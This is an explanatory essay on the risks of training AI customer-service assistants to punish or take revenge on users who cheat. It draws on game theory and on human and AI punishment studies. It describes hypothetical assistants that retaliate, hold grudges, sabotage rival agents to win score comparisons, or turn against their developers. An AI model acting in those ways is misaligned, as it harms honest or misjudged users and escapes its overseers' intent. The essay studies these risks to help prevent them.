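# Risks of training punitive or vindictive dispositions into AI assistants

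## What would it mean for an AI assistant to punish a user?

Some businesses let an AI assistant deal with customers directly and take small actions, such as making a refund or changing a booking. Because developers train these assistants to be cooperative, users can exploit them by taking the benefits of that cooperation while breaking the terms on which the business offers it. One possible remedy is to train assistants to retaliate, so that users expect bad consequences if they cheat. Such training might also make an assistant lastingly hostile towards users or lead it to resist its own developers, and any assistant that punishes can punish the wrong person. Developers would have to weigh these risks against the harm of leaving assistants exploitable.

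Suppose an online shop's assistant is allowed to give a customer up to 20 dollars in store credit, without asking for proof, when the customer reports that a parcel arrived broken. One customer reports a broken parcel every week, but the parcels arrive intact, and by the fifth claim the shop's records clearly show this. The assistant could respond in several ways, some much harsher than others.

| Response | What the customer loses | Retaliation? |
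|---|---|---|
| Decline the fifth credit | Money the shop never owed | No |
| Ask for a photograph with each later claim | A little time | No, if the aim is to check the claim |
| End the conversation | The chance to keep pressing a false claim | Usually not |
| Refuse a later claim that the assistant accepts as genuine | Money the shop does owe | Yes |
| Give deliberately poor answers about other orders | Service that other customers get | Yes |
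| Accuse the customer by name on a public review page | Reputation | Yes |

Retaliation means making someone worse off because of what they did to the assistant or to those it serves. Declining the fifth credit does not make the customer worse off in this sense, since it leaves them where any honest person with an intact parcel would be. Having to provide a photograph does, and the assistant asks for it because of the earlier lies, but only because they are evidence that the customer's word is less reliable. A rough check is whether the response would still make sense if the assistant cared only about deciding the next claim correctly. Asking for a photograph passes this check, and refusing a claim the assistant believes fails it. Ending the conversation can pass or fail, because the customer may also have had an honest question about a different order.

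Researchers who study punishment in humans and other animals disagree about whether withholding a benefit counts as punishment. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, start from a definition by the biologists Clutton-Brock and Parker, in which the victim of a cheat accepts a temporary loss to reduce the cheat's payoff, and the cheat then behaves more cooperatively. They exclude withholding a benefit because it is easy to see why anyone would stop giving to a cheat and much harder to see why anyone would accept a loss to hurt one. They add that outside the laboratory people often withhold help or walk away, and that the high rates of punishment in laboratory games may partly reflect a lack of other options.

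Their narrower usage suits the shop example, where hardly anyone would object to declining a false claim and the dispute is about the last three rows of the table. But one part of the biologists' definition, that the punisher gives something up, fits an AI assistant badly. A person who punishes usually loses time or money, or risks a fight. An assistant uses about as much computation on a poor answer as on a good one, so it largely lacks this restraint on punishing.

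### Punishing as a means and as an end

Suppose the assistant posts the public accusation. It may do so to deter lying, because the customer and everyone else who reads the page will then expect to be harmed if they lie. Or its only aim may be to harm the customer. An assistant has a punitive disposition if it stably tends to harm people it takes to be wrongdoers, whatever the motive. It has a vindictive disposition if it tends to value the wrongdoer's harm for its own sake, even when the harm deters nothing.

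People usually have both motives at once, so separating them takes some care. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) used a trust game to do this. A player could give five Swiss francs to a trustee, who received a multiple of the sum and returned half of it, a quarter or nothing. The player could then spend up to five more francs on punishment, with every 0.10 francs spent taking 0.20 from the trustee. In "open" games, the trustee got a message about the punishment. In "hidden" games, the trustee was never told about the punishment and could not work it out from the final payment, so it could not teach the trustee anything. In other games, a computer chose how much to return, which let the experimenters identify players who simply disliked earning less than the trustee.

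The 111 men who played the punisher still paid to punish unfair trustees in the hidden games, and they punished a deliberate refusal to return money more than an identical choice by the computer. They punished more often and more heavily in the open games, so they also cared about sending a message. Their self-reported motives were a poor guide to their behavior. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence at 3.06 as a motive and retribution at 1.75. Deterrence ratings correlated with the extra money players spent on open punishment (0.417), but retribution ratings had almost no correlation with spending on hidden punishment (0.017).

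Both results apply to the shop. Deliberately poor service that the customer never notices resembles the hidden games and can hardly count as a deterrent, though a shop could announce that it quietly gives cheats worse service, and the announcement might deter people even if no single instance did. An assistant's statement that it acted only to discourage fraud is also weak evidence of why it acted, because human explanations of punishment are unreliable and a language model learns to explain itself largely from human explanations.

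Vindictiveness belongs to a wider family of motives. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict involving AI systems, call an agent spiteful if it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. They list three kinds:

- Generalized spite is a motive to frustrate others as such. The shop's assistant would obstruct any customer, honest or not.
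- Vengeful spite is aimed at those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm. The assistant would want the lying customer to lose out. This is the kind that makes a disposition vindictive.
- Group-specific spite attaches to a category of people. After several frauds from one town, the assistant would want everyone with an address there to fare badly.

The condition in the definition matters in practice because a vengeful assistant could treat every honest customer well for months, and a developer who tested it only on them would find nothing wrong.

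*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) instead defines spite by its results, as an act that leaves both parties worse off on balance. That definition could count a well-meant deterrent that failed as spite, while excluding a cruel punishment that happened to save the shop money. A definition based on motive is more useful to a developer who wants to predict how an assistant will behave in new situations, although motive is much harder to observe than results.

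An assistant's motive for punishing a user is hard to observe because the same act can come from several motives. An accusation it posts on a review page can have the same wording whether it meant to deter or to hurt. Raihani and Bshary would add competition as a motive, since people often punish to catch up with someone or get ahead. Onlookers infer the motive from what they already believe. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) had 358 people read about invented societies in which an authority punished an unfamiliar act such as "daxing". When readers already thought the act was wrong, an authority who punished it looked much more concerned with justice than one who let it go. When they thought the act was harmless, punishing it made the authority look less just and more biased against the target. Saxe pointed out in MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025)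 that observers can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about what it means.

So two managers at the shop could read the same accusation, and one could see a firm response to fraud while the other saw a program bullying a customer over 20 dollars. They might settle the matter by varying the circumstances, but not by rereading the accusation. An assistant that punishes to deter should stop once the customer has closed the account and nobody else is watching, and it should prefer a small penalty to a large one if the small one works. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to remain able to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, but not out of a wish to harm the offender. They acknowledge that nobody has yet developed good tests for telling the two apart.

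### Where an assistant's dispositions come from

An AI assistant becomes patient or vengeful through training, not through code that a programmer writes to make it so. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, describes training in two steps, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text, most of it written by humans. The text includes revenge tragedies, feuds between neighbours and criminal sentencing decisions as well as polite replies to angry customers, and the model learns the patterns in all of them.

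Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pre-training leaves a model able to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic writes in a summary that, on this view, a user is in an important sense talking to a character rather than to the AI itself. If the proposal is right, training an assistant to retaliate also gives the model information about what sort of character the Assistant is.

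Much of post-training is fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. The shop's supplier could write a thousand sample conversations in which the assistant exposes a liar, and train the model to produce similar replies. Or it could have the model try out replies on simulated customers and reward those after which the customers stop lying. Finally, the shop adds written instructions that the model receives at the start of each conversation. These might include the limit on credits and a rule against naming customers in public. The instructions guide the model's behavior without changing the model itself, so in situations they don't cover, the assistant relies on the dispositions it has from training.

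*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. It includes a warning about generalization, the way behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Developers depend on generalization because they cannot train a model on every complaint a customer might make, but a model can learn a broader lesson than they intended. In the document's example, Claude is taught always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even where this does not serve the person. Claude might learn from this that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Askell and colleagues present this as Anthropic's current understanding and cite no experiment for it.

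The thousand sample conversations also don't determine which lesson a model learns. It could learn to expose people who lie about parcels, to make anyone who crosses the shop regret it, or to treat cheats as deserving to suffer. All three lessons produce the same replies to the samples, but they can lead to different replies when a customer makes an honest mistake, insults the assistant without cheating, or apologises and pays the money back. Some kinds of training, such as contests in which one player gains from another's loss, may favour the worst of the three.

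Askell and colleagues also explain that they apply words like "virtue" and "wisdom" to a model because they expect its reasoning to draw on human concepts, given how much human text it was trained on. "Grudge" can be similarly useful as a description of behaviour. An assistant holds a grudge if it keeps treating the customer worse after the reason for doing so has gone. Testers can look for this behaviour without assuming anything about whether the assistant feels angry, or feels anything.

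### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the theory of retaliation is based on a simple game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the shop, the customer cooperates by making honest claims and defects by lying, while the assistant cooperates by paying on trust and defects by refusing. The customer's points come first in each cell.

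| | Assistant pays | Assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer is honest** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Customer lies** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A lie earns the customer 5 instead of 3 if the assistant pays, and 1 instead of 0 if it refuses. The shop faces the same payoffs, since it keeps money it owes when it turns down an honest claim. In a single round, both players therefore have reason to defect, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

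Repetition changes this, because each player can respond to what the other did before. Over ten rounds, a customer who always lies to an assistant that always pays collects 50 points and leaves the shop with none. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The constant liar gets 5 points once and 1 point nine times against it, for a total of 14, while an honest customer gets 30. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. It is the closest strategy in the game to a grudge, though a player can follow it without spite. The constant liar gets 14 against grim trigger too, and the two strategies differ only in how they treat someone who reforms. A customer who lies in the first round and is honest afterwards earns 29 points against tit-for-tat, one fewer than a customer who never lied. The same customer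 earns 5 against grim trigger and has no reason to stay honest.

These totals assume that nobody makes a mistake. Noise means errors that turn a cooperative act into a defection or make it look like one. Suppose the customer and the assistant both play tit-for-tat, and in round three a genuine claim looks false because the shop's records show the wrong parcel. The assistant refuses to pay in round four. In round five, the customer responds to the refusal with a lie, while the assistant responds to the customer's honest claim in round four by paying. From then on the two take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second error at the wrong moment can leave both defecting, and tit-for-tat cannot then restore cooperation. *Factors of influence in prisoner's dilemma task*, a 2022 review, lists this among the strategy's main weaknesses. If both play grim trigger, the first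 error ends cooperation for good.

The game also has no move that corresponds to the public accusation. An assistant that plays tit-for-tat can retaliate only by refusing the next claim, even an honest one. Dreber, Rand and colleagues added a separate move for punishment in *Winners don't punish* (2008). Their 104 participants played repeated games in pairs, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. Cooperating meant paying 1 unit so that the other player received 2, or 3 in a second version, and defecting meant taking 1 unit from the other player. Some participants could also pay 1 unit to make the other player lose 4.

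When players could punish each other, cooperation rose from 21.2 to 52.4 per cent of choices in the first version of the game and from 43.0 to 59.7 per cent in the second. Average earnings did not rise significantly, because the punishments cancelled out the gains from extra cooperation. The highest earners tended to respond to defection by defecting, while the lowest earners tended to respond with punishment. This is a correlation, and players in these games could retaliate immediately, as some did, whereas a shop's customer may have no way to do so.

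## Why would anyone want an assistant that can retaliate?

Supporters of retaliation can point to experiments in which people exploited a cooperative AI more readily than a cooperative person. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine such experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited through an online labour market. Each person played one game once, for small sums of money, with either an anonymous human or an AI agent. The researchers told participants truthfully which kind of partner they had, and programmed the agent to cooperate as often as human players did in the same position.

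The clearest result came from the Trust game. The first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or leave the outcome to the second player. The second player, knowing that the first has trusted them, then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Of the second players, 75 per cent shared the points equally when their partner was human, but only 34 per cent did when it was an AI agent.

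| Game and role | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% | not asked | not asked |

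People cooperated less with the AI than with a human, even though they expected about as much cooperation from it (last two columns). This counts against one possible explanation, that people cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish.

Chicken and Stag Hunt help show why people exploited machines. Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that both players get nothing if both defect. In Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperative partner earns a player 100 points instead of 70. In Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperative partner earns 50 instead of 100, but leaves the partner with nothing. Someone who mainly wanted to beat a machine would still defect in Stag Hunt, but few people did, so most of the exploitation seems to have been for profit.

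Four further experiments repeated Trust and Chicken with new descriptions of the AI. Some participants were told that its earnings would go to the institution it represented, much like a shop's assistant. People still exploited the AI in Trust, but the effect was weaker in Chicken. The ninth experiment used a new game, Reciprocity, in which the second player can take a risk for the first player's benefit with nothing extra to gain. The first player then shares the winnings or keeps them all. Of the people who kept them all, those who had exploited an AI reported significantly less guilt than those who had exploited a human.

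The evidence is stronger for Trust than for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. With two-sided tests, the gap in Trust would still be clearly significant, but the gaps in the other two games would fall just outside the usual 5 per cent threshold. Every game was also a single encounter, so nobody had to fear retaliation. The experiments therefore show that many people will exploit a cooperative AI when they can, but not that a threat would stop them.

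### Replications and contrary results

The tendency to exploit AI agents more than humans varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 people in Japan who played the Trust game or the prisoner's dilemma. Second players in Trust shared with 66 per cent of humans and 56 per cent of AI agents. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size, so some exploitation of AI in particular may exist in Japan too. There is better evidence, at least in Trust, that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese players cooperated with humans and AI agents at almost identical rates. Those who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with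 0.7 among Americans.

People's willingness to exploit a machine also depends on who bears the loss. In most of the original experiments, the AI's points benefited nobody. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) varied this in an experiment where Americans chose repeatedly between an option that was better for themselves and one that was better for a partner. They favoured the partner about 30 per cent of the time when the partner was human, 24 per cent when it was a machine whose earnings went to a person, and between 9 and 13 per cent when nobody received the machine's earnings. The rate was 14 per cent when participants were told nothing about the earnings, and 132 of the 160 earlier studies the paper reviewed had left this information out. Much of the literature may therefore overstate how readily people would exploit an assistant that visibly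 acts for someone else.

Other experiments suggest that a partner's behaviour can matter more than whether it is a machine. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that a group's behaviour predicted people's cooperation, but the label "human" or "AI" did not. In its prisoner's dilemma, nearly half the participants expected cooperation and cooperated themselves, while fewer expected cooperation and exploited it.

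*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to supporting an assistant that does not always give way. The researchers recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner and a short exchange of messages in each round. Some students played with humans and others with agents based on the language model GPT-4. The researchers gave each agent a cooperative, selfish or fair character. The fair agents favoured equal outcomes but gave slightly more weight to their own, and they sometimes broke a promise to cooperate. When students knew what they were playing with, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans. They cooperated significantly less with the agents that always cooperated, and less still with the selfish ones.

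This is some evidence that unconditional kindness invites exploitation. It is weaker evidence for deterrence, because students never met the same agent twice, so they had no reason to fear later punishment from it. They may have cooperated because the fair agents seemed more like people, or because they expected other students to cooperate with them. The fair agents also did nothing harsher than defect.

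*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, an October 2026 review, still describes lower cooperation with artificial partners as a recurrent finding, which researchers call the "machine penalty". It adds that the outcome depends on the agent's strategy, users' expectations and the incentives. Advocates of retaliation can therefore cite a real tendency, strongest in one-off games where a machine's loss hurts nobody, but they can't claim that people cheat machines as a general rule.

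### When a threat makes honesty pay

In the shop's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish customer does better by lying to an assistant that always pays, with 5 points a round instead of 3. Suppose instead that the assistant plays grim trigger, and write δ for the chance that, after each round, there will be another. An honest customer expects 3 points now, 3δ from the next round, 3δ² from the one after that, and so on. The total is 3/(1 − δ). A customer who lies in the first round gets 5 points. The assistant then refuses every later claim, and the customer's best reply is to keep lying for 1 point a round, so the later rounds add δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if

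3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator, 5 − 3, is the immediate gain from a lie. The denominator, 5 − 1, is that gain plus the 2 points the customer loses in each later round by getting 1 instead of 3. If δ is exactly 1/2, there is one more round on average, so the expected loss of 2 points cancels the gain. Waiting before telling the first lie doesn't help, because the customer faces the same choice in every round.

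A more forgiving assistant needs a longer relationship to deter lying. Against tit-for-tat, a customer can lie once, accept one refusal and return to honesty, earning 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3. The lie is unprofitable only if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. The harsher strategy deters more customers, so a developer has a reason to consider it despite the damage it does after a mistake.

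Training could also make the threat more believable. Punishing someone after the fact often brings no immediate benefit, so a customer may doubt that it will happen. An assistant with a stable disposition to punish would carry out its threats anyway. That disposition is dangerous if the assistant targets the wrong customer or the punishment is no longer useful.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tests the theory with an AI that retaliates. The 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, some with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and some with another person. A player earned 37 points for defecting against a cooperator, 30 if both cooperated, 17 if both defected and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 0.35, and in the experiment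 that chance was 0.8.

GPT-5.2 almost always started by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first. It mostly played something like tit-for-tat, but in games without chat it often responded to a defection by defecting until the end of the game. In theory, a selfish player who knew this should have cooperated. Yet people who could not chat with it cooperated in only 49 per cent of rounds, and the researchers estimated that 40 per cent of them followed a strategy of always defecting.

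A single conversation with GPT-5.2 before each game raised human cooperation to 84 per cent and almost eliminated the strategy of always defecting. Judging by the published figures, GPT-5.2 threatened to punish defection in about 95 per cent of these conversations and promised to cooperate in about 98 per cent. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the threat, the promise and simply talking. The players without chat were also at a different university from those with it. Even so, the result suggests that a retaliating assistant deters poorly when people have to discover its policy for themselves. Players without chat did learn something from experience, as mutual cooperation rose from 34 per cent of rounds in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three.

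There is other evidence that punishment can help, though it doesn't show that punishment is the best remedy. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* reports that, in a game where nearly 2,000 people decided how much to contribute to a common fund, both punishments and rewards raised cooperation with partners whom people assumed to be machines. Neither alone closed the gap with partners assumed to be human, but the two together did.

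### Why real users have less to fear

Customers of a real shop have ways out that the players in these games lacked. One who has lied can open a new account, and grim trigger is harmless if the assistant does not recognise the person it means to refuse. Suppose it recognises a liar at each later visit with probability q, until it has caught them. The condition for honesty then becomes

q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

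For the threat to work, the assistant must recognise liars at least a quarter of the time when δ is 0.8, at least two thirds of the time when δ is 0.6, and every time when δ is 0.5. If new accounts are free and untraceable, q is zero and the threat fails however often the interaction is repeated. It also fails if a new account takes some effort, but the customer values that effort at less than the 2 extra points from a lie.

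Many customers also use a shop's assistant only once. Their δ is close to zero, so the threat of a refusal next month gives them little reason to be honest. A shop with many loyal customers could have an average δ well above 1/2 and still fail to deter the few who come only to cheat, because each customer responds to their own chance of returning. Sharing a list of liars with other shops would make the threat harder to escape, but one mistaken entry could then lead every shop using the list to refuse an honest customer.

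Finally, deterrence depends on what customers believe. A customer who has never heard of the policy acts as if the chance of punishment were zero, even if the assistant punishes every liar it catches. The shop then loses business and harms people it has misjudged, without preventing the first lie. Announcing the policy would help, as the conversations with GPT-5.2 suggest, but only if customers noticed the announcement and believed it. Deterrence is most plausible for an assistant that deals repeatedly with identifiable users who know its rules, such as a company's regular suppliers, and much less plausible for a public chatbot with anonymous users.

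### How often users mistreat assistants

The value of deterrence also depends on how much exploitation there is to deter. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, audited 777,453 English conversations with 25 models. They used an automatic search for phrases such as insults, threats and commands to ignore earlier instructions, along with an OpenAI classifier that flags toxic content. Based on the phrase matches and the classifier's flags for harassment and hate, 3.0 per cent of user messages appeared to mistreat the assistant. False alarms were common because people also swear in stories and ask for help with offensive text. After correcting for these, the researchers estimated the rate at 0.90 per cent.

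The 0.90 per cent figure is not a reliable rate for ordinary assistants. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from public sites, mainly Chatbot Arena, where people test and compare models and many try to break them. The detectors also miss some mistreatment. In a sample of 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, a human reader found 4 cases. That sample is too small to give a better estimate, but it means the true rate could be higher than 0.90 per cent.

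The audit by Zeng and colleagues separated harassment in a user's first message from harassment after the model had replied. Across 24 models, the rate of harassment in first messages ranged from 0.20 to 7.03 per cent, while the rate after a reply ranged only from 0.34 to 2.26 per cent. Most of the difference between models therefore seems to come from the users they attract rather than how they respond. A user who is hostile from the first message has not yet seen the assistant respond, so only a policy they already know about could deter them.

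The kind of hostility also changes as a conversation goes on. Attempts to pressure the model, including commands to drop its restrictions, were most common in first messages, at 1.14 per cent, and fell to about half that in second messages. Abusive language rose from 0.84 per cent of first messages to 1.25 per cent of twelfth messages, before any correction for false alarms. Hostility was also more common after the assistant had apologised, appearing in 3.16 per cent of those replies compared with 1.66 per cent of others. An assistant tends to apologise when something has already gone wrong, so this doesn't show that apologies cause hostility, but it is consistent with some of the abuse coming from frustrated people whose problem the assistant has failed to solve.

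An insult is different from exploitation. A customer who calls the shop's assistant useless takes nothing from the shop, while one who falsely reports a broken parcel takes up to 20 dollars. Commands that make a model drop its restrictions are closer to exploitation, because the user gets something the terms of service forbid. Insults can serve the same purpose if a user keeps up the pressure until an agent gives in. The audit counts all of these as mistreatment, but it cannot count polite fraud. Neither detector would flag a courteous but false claim that a parcel arrived broken, so the audit gives no estimate of how often users cheat or what it costs. An assistant that learned to punish the hostility these detectors find could leave a polite fraudster alone and punish an angry customer whose parcel really had broken.

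## How could training to punish produce a wish to harm?

A developer who trains an assistant to retaliate against liars can reward its actions but not its reasons for them. Macé and colleagues describe four ways that training could make an AI system spiteful, which they present as hypotheses rather than findings about existing models. They worry mainly that spiteful AI systems could do great damage by fighting each other, but all four routes could also apply to the shop's assistant. Some have more evidence than others.

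### Spite as a commitment device

A wish to harm can be useful because it leads other people to expect punishment. Suppose a successful lie moves 2 points from the shop to the customer, and punishing the liar takes 1 more point from the shop and 4 from the liar. After a lie, punishment looks like a mistake because the shop ends the round down 3 points instead of 2. An assistant that learns from each round's result will stop punishing. Customers will notice, and the shop will lose 20 points over ten rounds of lies.

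If the assistant gets an inner reward worth 2 points whenever a liar suffers, it values a round in which it punishes at −1. That is better than −2, so it keeps punishing. If customers give up after three punished lies, the shop loses only 9 points. The assistant that values harm scores better, and a developer who keeps the best-scoring assistants will also keep that motive.

MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014), in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, simulated a similar process. Their agents used Q-learning, a common method for learning from experience how much reward each action brings. Agents that collected more reward had more offspring, but each agent learned from its own inner reward, which could evolve. The agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong for experience to undo. Their bias against stealing was weaker, so they could quickly learn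 to rob those who didn't punish. Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) later found, in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, that the outcome depends on how the players learn, so rigid punishment is not inevitable.

This route works only if others can find out how the assistant tends to behave. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which evolution does not favour preferences about other players when nobody can observe those preferences. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021) suggests that costly punishment can benefit the punisher as a deterrent where others can look up recent punishments at some cost. A supplier would not create such pressure by training the assistant on fixed scripts, because the scripts do not change after a punishment, but it could do so by using simulated customers that learn from the assistant's record.

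### Spite as a direct proxy for reward

Harming others can also directly improve an agent's result, even if nobody learns of the harm. Suppose a supplier runs two candidate assistants in one simulated market and keeps whichever finishes with more points. One has 10 points and its rival has 13. The first could serve another customer and gain 2 points, but it would still lose, 12 to 13. It could instead give up 1 point to get one of its rival's completed sales cancelled, which would lower the rival's score by 5, and win 9 to 8. Sabotage is therefore the better choice when the supplier compares the candidates' scores, though serving the customer would be better if the supplier judged each candidate by its own total. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that selection on relative performance and tasks in which agents compete for a limited resource could both favour undesirable dispositions.

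A developer could create the same pressure while trying to train an assistant to deter lying. If the assistant is rewarded when simulated customers stop lying after its replies, harming a customer earns a reward only when the lying stops. But checking whether a customer has stopped lying takes several later visits, while a grader can judge from a single reply how much the liar stands to lose. If the developer rewards that loss instead, the assistant is rewarded for the harm itself.

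### Spite inferred or imitated from people

An assistant might also pick up spite from the people it learns from. Suppose the supplier trains it on replies by human shop staff, one of whom quietly moves known liars to the back of the queue. The liars never find out, so a wish to see them lose out explains this behaviour better than a wish to deter them. A model trained to reproduce the replies could pick up that wish to see liars lose out. Crockett and colleagues found in their hidden games that many people punish in this way.

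However, current models don't simply reproduce human ideas about malice. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares human and model explanations of a story in which an employee learns that colleagues have misled customers and either stays silent or reports them. In an earlier study, 201 people explained in their own words why the employee acted as he did. Between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of their answers, depending on the version of the story, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. At most 1 per cent of answers from Google's Gemma 4 12B mentioned such a motive. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent.

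The model could evidently represent revenge, but rarely did so without a reason. The experiment tested how the model explains someone else's conduct, so it is weak evidence of how the model would treat a person who cheated it. Still, training an assistant on a thousand conversations in which a customer has just cheated it would repeatedly supply the kind of reason the original story lacked.

Evidence from a game with punishment also counts against simple imitation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four agents decided over ten rounds how much to put into a shared pot. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12), so the agents were not taking revenge as people do. Some still punished the most conspicuous contributor from the start, before anyone had done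 anything to them.

### Spite as a failure of generalization

Finally, even without any reward for spite, a model may learn a punishment that works in training and then apply it too harshly elsewhere. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with grim trigger, the strategy of never cooperating again after the other player defects.

Suppose one model plays tit-for-tat with the shop's simulated customers and another plays grim trigger. If the customers are always honest, both models pay every claim and earn 3 points a round, or 30 over ten rounds. The models would respond very differently to a lie, but they never encounter one, so the more forgiving model cannot earn a higher reward.

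Suppose that in each round there is a 0.001 chance that the customer makes a false claim by mistake. The chance of at least one mistake in ten rounds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. If the mistake comes in round four, a customer facing tit-for-tat can accept one refusal and return to honesty, which leaves the shop with 29 points. A customer facing grim trigger has no reason to be honest again, and the shop gets 15. Averaged over all the rounds in which the mistake could happen, the shop gets about 11 points less with grim trigger than with tit-for-tat. Because only about one episode in a hundred contains a mistake, the average loss is about 0.11 points out of 30, which could easily go unnoticed amid the chance variation in a training run.

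More frequent mistakes or longer episodes would test the punishment more often.

| Chance of a mistake in each round | Rounds in an episode | Episodes with at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.6% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 40.1% |

A developer could also begin some episodes immediately after a mistake, so that each one tests how the model responds. But frequent tests help only if harshness lowers the reward, and in this game it may raise it. Suppose a very patient customer stays honest after the mistake in round four while grim trigger refuses every claim. The shop then gets 5 points a round and finishes with 39, compared with 29 under tit-for-tat. A developer who counted only the shop's earnings would select for grudges. To avoid this, the reward must also reflect what honest customers lose when the assistant refuses them.

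The argument is weaker early in training, when simulated customers would probably lie often and the model would carry out its threat many times before everyone settled into cooperation. The effect would depend on which punishments worked best at that stage. Raihani and Bshary cite experiments in which defectors responded to light punishment but not to harsh punishment, which would favour the gentler model.

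The other weak point is that a model can follow grim trigger without wanting anyone to suffer. Macé and colleagues suggest that training could still produce that desire, because wanting cheats to suffer may be easier for a model to learn than working out and imposing only the penalty needed to change a particular customer's next claim. Nobody has shown that the vindictive motive is easier for language models to learn, so this step remains a conjecture.

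### Do people take revenge to deter?

Human revenge may be an example of a deterrent that generalized badly. Macé and colleagues quote a review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), *Revenge*, which concludes that deterrence may be among the least influential immediate causes of revenge. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another. They also take revenge in economic games on partners they know they won't meet again. Vengeful people often feel less safe from future harm than others do, which is hard to explain if they take revenge to protect themselves. People do mention deterrence when researchers ask for their reasons, but Jackson and colleagues cite evidence that these explanations are rationalizations.

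McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, interpret revenge between strangers differently, arguing that it evolved as a deterrent among people who met the same few others repeatedly. Today the same psychology can make drivers furious with strangers they will never meet again. As signs that revenge is designed to deter, they note that victims retaliate more when an audience has seen the provocation, and that in one study the presence of a third person doubled the chance that an argument between two men in the street would turn violent.

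The two accounts are compatible, because Jackson and colleagues discuss people's motives while McCullough and colleagues discuss why those motives evolved. If McCullough and colleagues are right, the lesson for AI training is worrying. Evolution favoured revenge because it deterred harm, yet it produced an anger that persists where deterrence is impossible.

Other researchers doubt that people are as retributive as this suggests. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* discusses evidence that punishers' satisfaction depends on how the offender responds. People who cared only about retribution should be equally satisfied whatever the response. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) proposes that people want both compensation for the victim and an extra penalty that deters. In its experiments,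 74 Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia and 600 Americans wanted harsher punishment when the victim had suffered more, even if the offender had gained no more, and larger extra penalties for repeated and intentional offences. People who match punishment to harm may therefore want to repair the damage rather than see someone suffer.

The largest of these studies found less punishment than the theories might suggest. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six games in which another player might steal 20 pence. In most of the games, they could then pay 10 pence to take 30 from the other player. In one game, a computer decided whether the theft took place. Someone who punishes to deter should not punish that theft, while someone seeking revenge, as the researchers define it,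 still would.

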